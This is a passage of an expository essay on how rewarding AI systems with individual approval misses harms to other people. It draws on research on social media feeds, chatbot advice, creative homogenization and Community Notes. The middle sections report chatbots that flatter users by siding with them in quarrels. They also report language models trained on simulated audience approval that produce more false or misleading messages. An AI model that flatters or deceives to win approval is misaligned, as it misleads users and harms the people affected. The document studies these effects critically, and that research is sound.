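People are not entirely selfish, so a rater might give S a lower rating because it makes the board worse for others. Economists call such preferences other-regarding, as opposed to self-regarding. If they are strong enough, the ratings will reflect the harm to others that purely self-regarding ratings leave out.

In the example, a rater has to care quite strongly about strangers to reject S. The other users lose 1.98 in total from one S notice, so a rater who knows this will reject S only if they give each stranger's welfare more than about 0.51 of the weight they give their own. A rater who gives strangers a weight of 0.25 still picks S, by a margin of about 0.5 instead of 1. The developer can't tell this rater from one who cares nothing for others and likes S half as much.

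With 10,000 users and the same harm to each, a weight of just over 0.005 would be enough. However, the rater has to know that the harm exists and roughly how large it is, and can't learn either from two notices on a screen. Concern for others therefore helps most with harms that are visible in the item itself, such as an insult, and least with small harms that add up across many people.

### Asking about rules instead of items

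A developer could instead ask users which rule the system should follow for everybody. Each user would then compare −0.98 with 0, and all 100 would choose plain notices. A reward model trained on those answers would correctly favor plain notices.

This is a good answer to the problem, and it is consistent with the argument because the new information comes from asking a different question. The developer could not have obtained it by merging the old ratings differently. Coyne already suggests asking representatives a question of this kind about offensive content, namely whether a system should be able to produce a reply at all.

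The answers are reliable only if users accurately estimate how much each S notice harms the others. If each notice lowered the others' payoffs by 0.005, universal S would leave everyone at about 0.5, and a rule against S would eliminate that gain. The break-even loss is about 0.01. A user would need evidence from a crowded board, or from someone who had measured the effect, to know whether the true loss is above or below that.

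Users might also want exceptions. If they allow S for emergencies, they may disagree about what counts as one, and the developer again needs a way to combine conflicting views.

Even a rule that everyone supports needs enforcement. Suppose half the users get their notices from a system that follows the rule and half from a competitor that doesn't. The competitor's users end up at 0.02 and the others at −1, and anyone who switches to the competitor gains 1. A developer that acts alone on the collective preference may therefore lose its users. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that individually aligned systems can still form a harmful collective.

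Groups do sometimes solve such problems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that preserved shared resources by setting and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues apply her findings to software. They propose that contributors and reviewers agree on the evidence every contribution must include, such as a test that reproduces a bug and an account of which parts the contributor checked by hand. Maintainers would return incomplete contributions and limit how many contributions repeat offenders can have open at once.

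Requirements like these move some of the work back to the person who benefits. In the S example, recipients would stop preferring S if a requirement added more than 1 to each recipient's effort. The proposals are largely untested, and Baltes and colleagues recommend that projects measure review effort and defects before and after adopting them. The same measurements could also be used to estimate the burden that ratings leave out.

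### Informed preferences and group interests

Some philosophers hold that a person's interests are just what that person would prefer if fully informed. On this view, the trouble with S is that the users don't understand its effects, and the remedy is to tell them.

But the 100 users could know every number in the example and still choose S for themselves, because it is worth 1 more to each of them whatever the rest do. The same informed users would choose plain notices for everybody. Information alone doesn't determine which of these preferences a system should act on. "What people would prefer if informed" agrees with the collective interest here only if it means their preferences about rules for the whole group, rather than about their own notices.

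Working out people's informed preferences also requires judgements that can't be derived from a list of preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025) point out that someone has to decide what counts as full information and which choices to set aside because of conditions such as addiction.

In the S example, "collective interest" means only the welfare of 100 individuals, each of whom ends at −0.98 when they could have had 0. This also answers the objection that only individuals have interests, not groups.

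The objection has more force when the members' situations differ. Suppose ten of the 100 users gain 3 from S instead of 1. If everyone receives S, those ten end at 1.02 and the other 90 at −0.98. The average is −0.78, so plain notices are still better on average, but switching to them would leave those ten worse off. To call plain notices the collective interest, we now have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Most real cases probably combine an externality with some disagreement like this, which makes claims about what is good for the group less certain.

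### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI should be aligned with standards that all the affected parties negotiate, rather than with preferences. A system would follow norms, or shared expectations about how to behave, even when a user would prefer it not to.

Like a rule that users choose by vote, a norm against capital letters in routine notices would prevent the harm from S, and everyone on the board has reason to accept it. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind norms as well. A preference ordering can show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, but not that the first group is thinking of the search for truth and the second of people's safety. Reasons also help with new cases. If a system represents that residents avoid capitals so that urgent news will stand out, it can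 infer that a warning about a gas leak may use them.

Edelman and colleagues also argue that shared goals are hard to discover when institutions measure something simpler. In education, for example, public debate may centre on test scores, so nobody states the aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. They acknowledge that their alternative to preference models is still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

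### Aspirations and paternalism

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful norms. They would instead train AI systems to meet fixed standards. A system would aim for competence at the user's task, using only accurate, honest and lawful means. Within those limits, it could adapt to different cultures and values. They argue that these standards reflect what people hope AI systems will be like, even though people often reward flattery in the moment.

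The proposal mainly addresses the gap between what a person rewards and what that person aspires to, and does less about harm to others. An S notice can be accurate, honest, lawful and very effective for finding a lost cat, so a system that met all four standards could still write one for everybody.

The requirement of lawfulness covers some externalities, such as the harm that fraud and bribery do to other people. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2019 finding by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, that 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. Using connections may be sensible for each person when everyone else does, but the practice makes the services worse for people in general. An AI system that helped each user find useful connections would reinforce the practice. But many harmful externalities, such as those of long-winded bug reports,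 are legal.

The proposal also risks paternalism, since somebody must decide which of a person's wishes are aspirations and which are flaws. Kazeev and Phan recognise one form of this risk in training systems on outcomes instead of approval. Patients may follow a treatment more closely if a system exaggerates its confidence in it, so a system trained only on their health could learn to mislead them. The researchers therefore treat honesty as a limit that good results can't override. This rules out lying to people for their own good, but a system could still steer them by what it emphasises or refuses to do.

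Refusing to write S notices needn't be paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for their own benefit, while a limit on S protects the other 99 users, much as a limit on noise protects neighbours. The case for such a limit is strongest if the users have agreed to it. If the developer has only guessed at the harm, the limit may take away something harmless that everyone wanted.

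### Limiting the cost to other people

Developers could also write such limits into the mathematics of training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. They then find the policy with the highest average welfare that meets a chosen set of conditions. One of these applies to every person n:

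average welfare of everyone except n ≥ the same average under a reference policy − b

The developer chooses the reference policy, such as the current system, and the tolerance b. Suppose one user would gain 5 from an S notice and the other 99 would lose 0.02 each. The total gain is 3.02, so maximising average welfare would mean sending the notice. If plain notices are the reference and b is 0, the condition forbids sending it because the others' average welfare falls by 0.02. The condition allows it if b is 0.02.

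A different condition sets a minimum for each person's own welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this using 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses. Both ordinary reward learning and maximising average welfare left some people worse off than if the system had chosen between responses at random. Setting a minimum removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare. The drop came from a small number of people whom the minimum protected and whose inclusion made everyone else worse off. A limit on harm to others would tend to reduce such people's influence, so a developer who wants both protections may have to choose between them.

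Neither condition supplies the information that ordinary ratings lack. The framework uses each person's estimated preferences to value all the system's decisions, including those made for other people. This makes sense if people have said how they want a system to allocate kidneys, one of the other cases in the study. But if users had compared only notices written for themselves, the calculation would assume that anyone who liked receiving S also liked everyone else receiving it. It would count 99 small harms to each user as 99 benefits, and universal S would pass every test. To set a useful limit, the developer would first have to ask people about the notices their neighbours receive, or measure how those notices affect them.

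## Experiments on content selected by individual approval

Researchers have measured some of the effects that ordinary ratings leave out, in social media feeds and in chatbot experiments. Most of these studies test one part of the externality argument, such as whether people approve of a kind of content or whether it harms other people.

### Hostile posts and stated preferences

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies, which can differ from what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants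 then read both sets, shuffled together, and reported what emotions each tweet expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how the tweet made them feel about each political side.

The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread), and more hostility between political sides (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Participants liked the engagement-based tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but liked the political ones less (0.18 SD).

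The researchers then ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This approval-based feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from people on that side. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the feeds.

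Approval was therefore a better guide than engagement, but it mainly protected the person who gave it. When several tweets had the same approval score, Milli and colleagues tried putting the less hostile ones first. This small change to the ranking greatly reduced hostility without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

The approval ranking was exploratory, and about half of the tweets it could choose from were ones Twitter's algorithm had already picked. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts from their opponents. Milli and colleagues discuss an earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that, even on reflection, people may favour their own political side but not their own race or religion.

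### Changing people's feeds

Reactions to single tweets may fade quickly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for effects that outlast a visit to the site by using a browser extension to change the feeds of American X users. A language model identified posts that expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

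Of the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than their control group. Both margins of error nearly included zero. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were browsing, but the survey a day after the experiment showed no change.

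Neither change had a significant effect on engagement. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This is some evidence against the idea that engagement ranking favours hostility itself, although Milli and colleagues found more hostility in Twitter's engagement-based feed.

A much larger experiment found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization, the tendency to like one's own party's supporters and dislike the other's, by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a random person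 with a normal feed about 50.8% of the time. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and the change in polarization was only narrowly significant. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, but this is weaker confirmation than five independent comparisons would give, because Stray and colleagues compared all of them with the same control group. Many participants also skipped the final survey, which received 3,739 responses.

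Approval and a wider benefit can conflict, but they don't have to. One of the rankings added news from credible and politically varied sources. It reduced polarization the most (0.044 SD), but it also worsened users' reported experience of the platforms the most (0.068 SD). A developer who selected rankings by user experience would probably have dropped it. Another ranking promoted constructive posts and moved insulting ones down. It reduced polarization almost as much (0.042 SD) without significantly worsening user experience. A ranking of political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value had no significant effect on polarization by itself.

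Other experiments have found no significant effect on polarization. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 4,965 American users spent about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues cite a similar result from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, when a chronological feed changed the political content people saw but not their measured political attitudes.

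Some effects of X's algorithm did last, however. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on participants who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss this kind of influence. A change in policy views doesn't in itself harm others, though. X's algorithm also promoted conservative content in 2023, so another platform's algorithm might not have the same effect.

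These experiments also measured the attitudes of the people whose feeds changed, not the effect on the people they interacted with. Participants were scattered across platforms with millions of users, so their friends' feeds stayed the same and writers had no reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changes everyone's feed, but their experiment couldn't test this.

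### Advice that takes the user's side

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the answer may affect the friend, who doesn't get to rate it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the top comment said yes. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because of how the researchers selected the posts, so the 51% shows that the models often disagreed with Reddit's judgement but doesn't measure how often people in general would side with the poster.

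The researchers then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

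| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The tone of the reply made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling participants that a person had written it. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that, in both the first and third experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher, said they were about 13% more likely to use the same AI for similar questions, and trusted it more. A developer who selected replies by these ratings would choose the ones that made users less willing to apologise.

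The main weakness is that the live chat had no neutral version of the AI for comparison. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The gap of 0.49 points could have arisen even if flattery had no effect and criticism made people more apologetic. Participants might also have rated a neutral adviser as highly as the flattering one, since the experiment shows only that they preferred support to condemnation.

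Less willingness to apologise may not always have been a bad result. The imagined conflicts came from posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster, but the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chat, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The study measured participants' intentions straight after one conversation and didn't follow up to see whether they apologised or how the other person felt.

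Later work uses a better comparison and covers a longer period. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five studies with 3,075 participants. One study randomly assigned people to repeated advice from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. In another, participants talked to all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. This tests preference much more fairly than comparing flattery with condemnation. The harm described in the title falls on users, who find talking to people harder and less rewarding, but their friends may also lose out if users talk to them less.

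Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on users' approval to see whether it became more sycophantic. But the models that Kirk and colleagues trained on participants' ratings did become more sycophantic, and OpenAI suspected that a reward based on thumbs up and down had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

### Similar stories, essays and chess openings

Sameness is a clearer example of an effect that nobody can judge from a single item. Suppose ten people each write a story using one of ten plots. If they choose at random, they will use about 6.5 different plots on average. Now suppose an AI system always suggests the same plot, and each person takes the suggestion 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. They will then use only about four. The suggested plot may be better than most, so the stories that use it may deserve higher ratings, but someone who reads all ten will keep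 seeing the same plot.

A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser made this problem widely known. They gave some writers access to plot ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other than those written without AI ideas (*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, 2025). *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that the least creative writers gained most and that writers tended to stay close to the ideas they had received.

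Research on other kinds of work has found similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human-written essays added roughly two to eight times as much to a collection's range of meaning as GPT-4's essays did. These studies compared people with a model working alone, whereas people who use AI usually add something of their own. *One Tool, One Taste?* examines vibe coding, in which a person describes software and an AI tool writes it, and concludes that it supports individual creativity but reduces variety in what people produce.

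*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, cites work by Riedl and Bogert on 52,000 chess players outside the laboratory. Feedback from chess software improved players' results, but their openings became more alike. Chess software is designed to win games, not to gain human approval, so approval isn't the only thing that can make people's choices converge, and a single source of good advice may be enough.

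The results also vary a good deal. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a contest for business ideas in which people working alone produced more novel solutions, while solutions made with AI scored higher for feasibility and value. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found that people's ideas were less diverse in some settings when they worked with AI, and that estimates of AI's effect on creativity differed widely between studies. The AI model people used was the only factor that consistently helped explain the creativity gains.

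How the tool works also affects diversity. *Diverse AI Personas* presents evidence that an AI system can reduce the loss of diversity by giving suggestions in the voices of different characters. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and people, and mainly showed that diversity can fall. It tests which design choices preserve diversity and tries to predict how diversity changes under different designs.

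People who use different AI systems might also produce more varied work, but only if the systems make different suggestions. An experiment in which everyone uses the same tool can't show whether a market with several assistants would have the same problem.

Greater similarity also isn't necessarily harmful. Chess players who converge on better openings may lose nothing they care about. Readers of short stories probably do value variety, but measuring the similarity between texts doesn't show how much they would give up for it. To decide whether AI ideas leave readers worse off, researchers would have to ask people to rate whole collections, so that the ratings reflect both the loss of variety and the gain from better individual stories.

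### Competing for simulated audiences

Unlike these experiments, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on approval and then measured the harm, in simulation. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 different people, comparing two messages at a time and picking a favourite.

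El and Zou used two training methods. In the first, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict what each audience member would think of the messages. They then compared each trained model with its original version and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second method.

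| Task | Model | Wins against original | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one post about a bombing, for example, a trained model gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in election statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in social media posts. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more approval, so content can become more popular without making more false claims.

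The percentage increases in the paper's abstract make the effects look larger and neater than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but from a base of 1.7%. The abstract also reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain increased misleading pitches by 5.7%.

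Some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. El and Zou tested the sales models on 1,024 products, so if each product had one pitch, Llama's misleading pitches would have increased from about 23 to 27. Qwen's misleading pitches increased although it hardly became more persuasive, which suggests that the training itself may have caused the increase. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate this effect from that of audience approval.

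The only test with real people involved Llama's sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the figure for the simulated customers. This supports the claim that people found the trained model more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether they bought more, whether the misleading claims caused the preference, or whether anyone was worse off.

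A customer who buys a phone case because of a false claim about its material is harmed by their own choice, so this is deception rather than an externality. The election task is closer to the problem of the notices in capitals. Suppose two candidates both switch from the original Llama to the trained one. Each would still win about half the comparisons, but 6.4% of their statements would contain disinformation instead of 5.1%. This could affect everyone who lives with the election result, including people who never read the statements. El and Zou didn't test this case, but it follows from giving both sides the same model.

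### Support for the externality argument

Experiments with people give reasonable support to the first premise, that people rate content by its value to themselves. Selecting tweets by Twitter users' approval removed attacks on their own side but kept attacks on the other side. People also gave higher ratings to an AI that defended them in a quarrel, although there was no neutral adviser for comparison. But people don't always reward content that divides them. Twitter users disliked many of the political tweets that engagement ranking selected.

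The second premise is that some effects fall on other people or appear only at scale. The best evidence for it is the similarity between AI-assisted stories. Cheng and colleagues found a plausible harm to other people, but measured it through the user's intentions. Evidence that feeds make people more hostile is mixed, and the effects researchers do find are small. The last premise, that no way of merging ratings can recover information they don't contain, follows from logic and needs no experiment, but experiments can show how much the missing information matters.

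That question remains open for deployed assistants. None of these studies compared the total benefit to users with the total harm to everyone else, or followed an assistant trained on approval until its effects had spread through a group. A company could do both by giving a new version of its assistant to everyone in some workplaces or schools and to nobody in others, then surveying everyone there, including those who never use it. Comparing whole groups would reveal harms that an ordinary A/B test misses, such as those caused by the notices in capitals.

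## Methods that learn from groups

Ordinary reward learning treats raters as interchangeable. Several newer methods instead use information about who agrees with whom, have people discuss a question before they judge it, or keep different views separate. These methods address different problems with ordinary ratings. Raters disagree, and their comparisons don't show how much they care. Ratings of single items leave out effects on other people, and a pool of paid raters usually has no authority to decide for everyone else.

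Bridging methods score content by how much people who usually disagree approve of it. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before reaching a view. In public-input projects, people say which principles an AI system should follow. Some developers train several reward models, or a policy that reflects each view in proportion to its support. Personalisation adapts the system to each user.

| Method | Disagreement | How much people care | Effects on other people | Authority to decide |
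|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Favours what both sides approve of | No measure | Included only if raters consider them | Raters judge each item, but the company sets the rule |
| Deliberation | Looks for a position most members accept | People can explain it in words | People can raise them | Depends on who takes part and whether the result is binding |
| Public input on principles | Keeps principles with broad support | No measure | Included if people know about them | Usually advisory |
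| Several reward models or proportional policies | Keep different views in the output | No measure | Left out | Stays with the developer |
| Personalisation | Avoids the need to merge preferences | Comparable within one person, not between people | Left out, and sometimes made worse | Each user decides alone |

A developer who wants to compare the strength of different people's preferences would still need richer feedback and a common scale.

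### How bridging works

The best-known example of bridging is Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

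Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the formula at the core of X's and Meta's systems:

rating ≈ constant + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how far a rater departs from it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes a note's own score as the helpfulness that remains after accounting for raters' leniency and viewpoints. This score is the main test for publication, though a note must also meet other conditions.

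The algorithm takes the record of who rated which note, and how, and finds the numbers that best predict those ratings, with a penalty for large values. Raters don't state their politics, but two people who regularly give the same notes opposite ratings will end up with viewpoints on opposite sides of zero. The penalty keeps a note's score close to zero until the note has a reasonable number of ratings.

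Suppose 100 people, 80 on one side and 20 on the other, rate two notes. To keep the sums simple, we ignore leniency and the penalty, include the constant in each note's score, and give the two sides viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Note | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Raw approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
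| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |

For P, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the larger side and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the smaller side. P leads on raw approval because its supporters are on the larger side, but Q leads on bridging. If 95 of the 100 raters were on the larger side, P's raw approval would rise to 86%, but its own score would stay at 0.5.

In this simple case, a note's own score is the average of the two sides' approval rates. Each side has equal weight, so one person on the smaller side counts as much as four on the larger side. This weighting is hard to justify for counting votes, but it makes more sense for deciding which corrections to publish, because a correction is more useful if people from both sides will believe it.

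An average can still give a high score to a note with lopsided support. A note approved by everyone on one side and 30% of the other would score 0.65, which is higher than Q's score. The formula therefore needs more rules to ensure that both sides support a note.

### Thresholds and safeguards

According to Selvam and colleagues, X normally requires a note's own score, which excludes the constant, to be above 0.40. If the constant were 0.17, for example, Q would score 0.43 and pass, while P would score 0.33 and fail. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives a second basic condition, that the size of the note's viewpoint term must be below 0.5.

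X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, and sometimes more. It checks for groups of accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that passes provisionally may have to wait for more ratings. Its status becomes fixed after two weeks.

The production system represents each rater's viewpoint with a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. More numbers could represent other disagreements, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then look for agreement between people with different tastes in humour or writing style.

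### Accuracy, speed and coverage

A study by Allen and colleagues, cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The result is encouraging, though it covers a subject with a large body of published evidence. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, also cite estimates that an attached note reduces reposts by 46% and that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

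A note can't prevent reposts that happen before it appears. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes faster publication as one of the best opportunities to reduce the spread of misinformation. Even X's automated note writers often start late, because they choose from lists of posts that users have questioned. In June 2026, the typical post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list and ten hours old when it reached the smallest, where user demand was strongest.

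Most notes never appear publicly. By late January 2025, volunteers had proposed 1.85 million notes, of which 7.9% had Helpful status and 4% had Not Helpful status. The other 88% were undecided, although 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful". Notes remain undecided partly because they get too few ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten to be published, and in the June 2026 data, 54% of undecided notes had fewer. The rest had enough ratings but hadn't met the conditions.

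If one side rejects an accurate note, X will normally not show it on the post. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to appear on subjects that are easier to fact-check. A system designed to publish only what both sides accept will therefore be weakest where people disagree about the facts.

### Manipulation

To publish a bad note on a bridging system, someone has to make it look popular with both sides, which is harder than just adding false votes. But in simulations using X's data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could move up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. The simulations covered only the core formula, without the other safeguards. X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score from the ratings of people it asked to rate, so a group can't rely on choosing which notes it rates.

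Hiding a good note may be easier. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its Helpful status. The appeal may not have been the cause, because published notes attract more ratings anyway, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

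### Training note writers on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training language models on Community Notes data, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. Its reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, instead of one overall score. If it predicted 90% approval from one side and 10% from the other, training could favour a note with broader support.

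X's automated system for writing notes, the Community Writer, now uses a version of the language model Grok trained on data about which notes people found helpful. When users question a post, a small model first estimates whether any note on it is likely to reach Helpful status. The trained Grok and an ordinary version then research the post and each write up to three notes, or none. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, including those that repeat recent mistakes or cite sources that don't match an image in the post. After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings if it looks unpromising.

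X also limits how much automated writers can submit, using this measure of success:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all rated notes

The hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can submit 500. Approval across viewpoints therefore affects how the model is trained, which of its drafts are selected and how many notes it can submit for rating.

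In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, so its notes became Helpful about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deleted weak ones early. Miller and colleagues also report that the number of new Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X first admitted AI writers.

The evaluation doesn't show how much of this success came from training on community feedback, because the system also chose easier posts, filtered drafts and deleted failures. The evaluation measured approval, not accuracy. People still decide which notes appear, but the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Independent fact-checkers could test for this problem by comparing the accuracy of successful AI notes with that of successful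 human notes on the same subjects.

People still write notes on posts that the system misses. Of the posts with a Helpful note by a person, 73% appeared on the largest list available to AI writers, and 56% passed the Community Writer's first filter. Among all posts with Helpful notes, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had no human proposal. Some of that 42% might have received a human note if the AI note hadn't appeared first.

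### When both sides approve and the result is bad

Bridging reduces errors specific to one side but not errors that both sides share. Suppose 70% of people on each side believe the same myth about food safety and approve a note that repeats it. The note scores 0.7, higher than Q. More ratings from the same population would make that score more precise but would not correct the error.

The incentives for raters could add to the problem. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) examined the first four years of Community Notes, in which volunteers gained standing when their ratings matched a note's final status. This rewards careful rating when the final status is right, but it also gives volunteers a reason to predict how others will rate. Someone who knows that a popular note is wrong may lose standing by rejecting it.

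Agreement can also come at the expense of people who don't rate. Suppose two groups of residents disagree about almost everything on their message board, but 90% of each approve a post recommending a shortcut through the next village. The post gets a high bridging score, even though it sends more traffic through the village. Inviting the villagers to rate might not help if the algorithm still divides people only by politics, because they would be a minority in both groups and the residents could outvote them.

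Broad appeal may not be enough to produce a wider benefit, since the cross-party ranking that Stray and colleagues tested had no clear effect on polarization by itself.

### Deliberation with AI assistance

Deliberation gives people a chance to explain their judgments and change their minds, which a rating doesn't. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, uses language models to help small groups find a statement that their members can support.

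Each participant first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions. A personalised reward model then predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Participants read the chosen statement and write criticisms, which the language model uses to draft revised statements. Finally, the group chooses between the initial and revised statements.

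This process still combines people's preferences, using a voting rule that someone had to choose. But the statements they judge are written for that particular group, and people can object before the process ends. A minority that can't win the vote may still get its concern into the text.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced facilitator. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points. That could reflect better understanding, but people might also agree more after reading a vague or persuasive statement. Asking participants about the opposing arguments some months later would help to distinguish these explanations.

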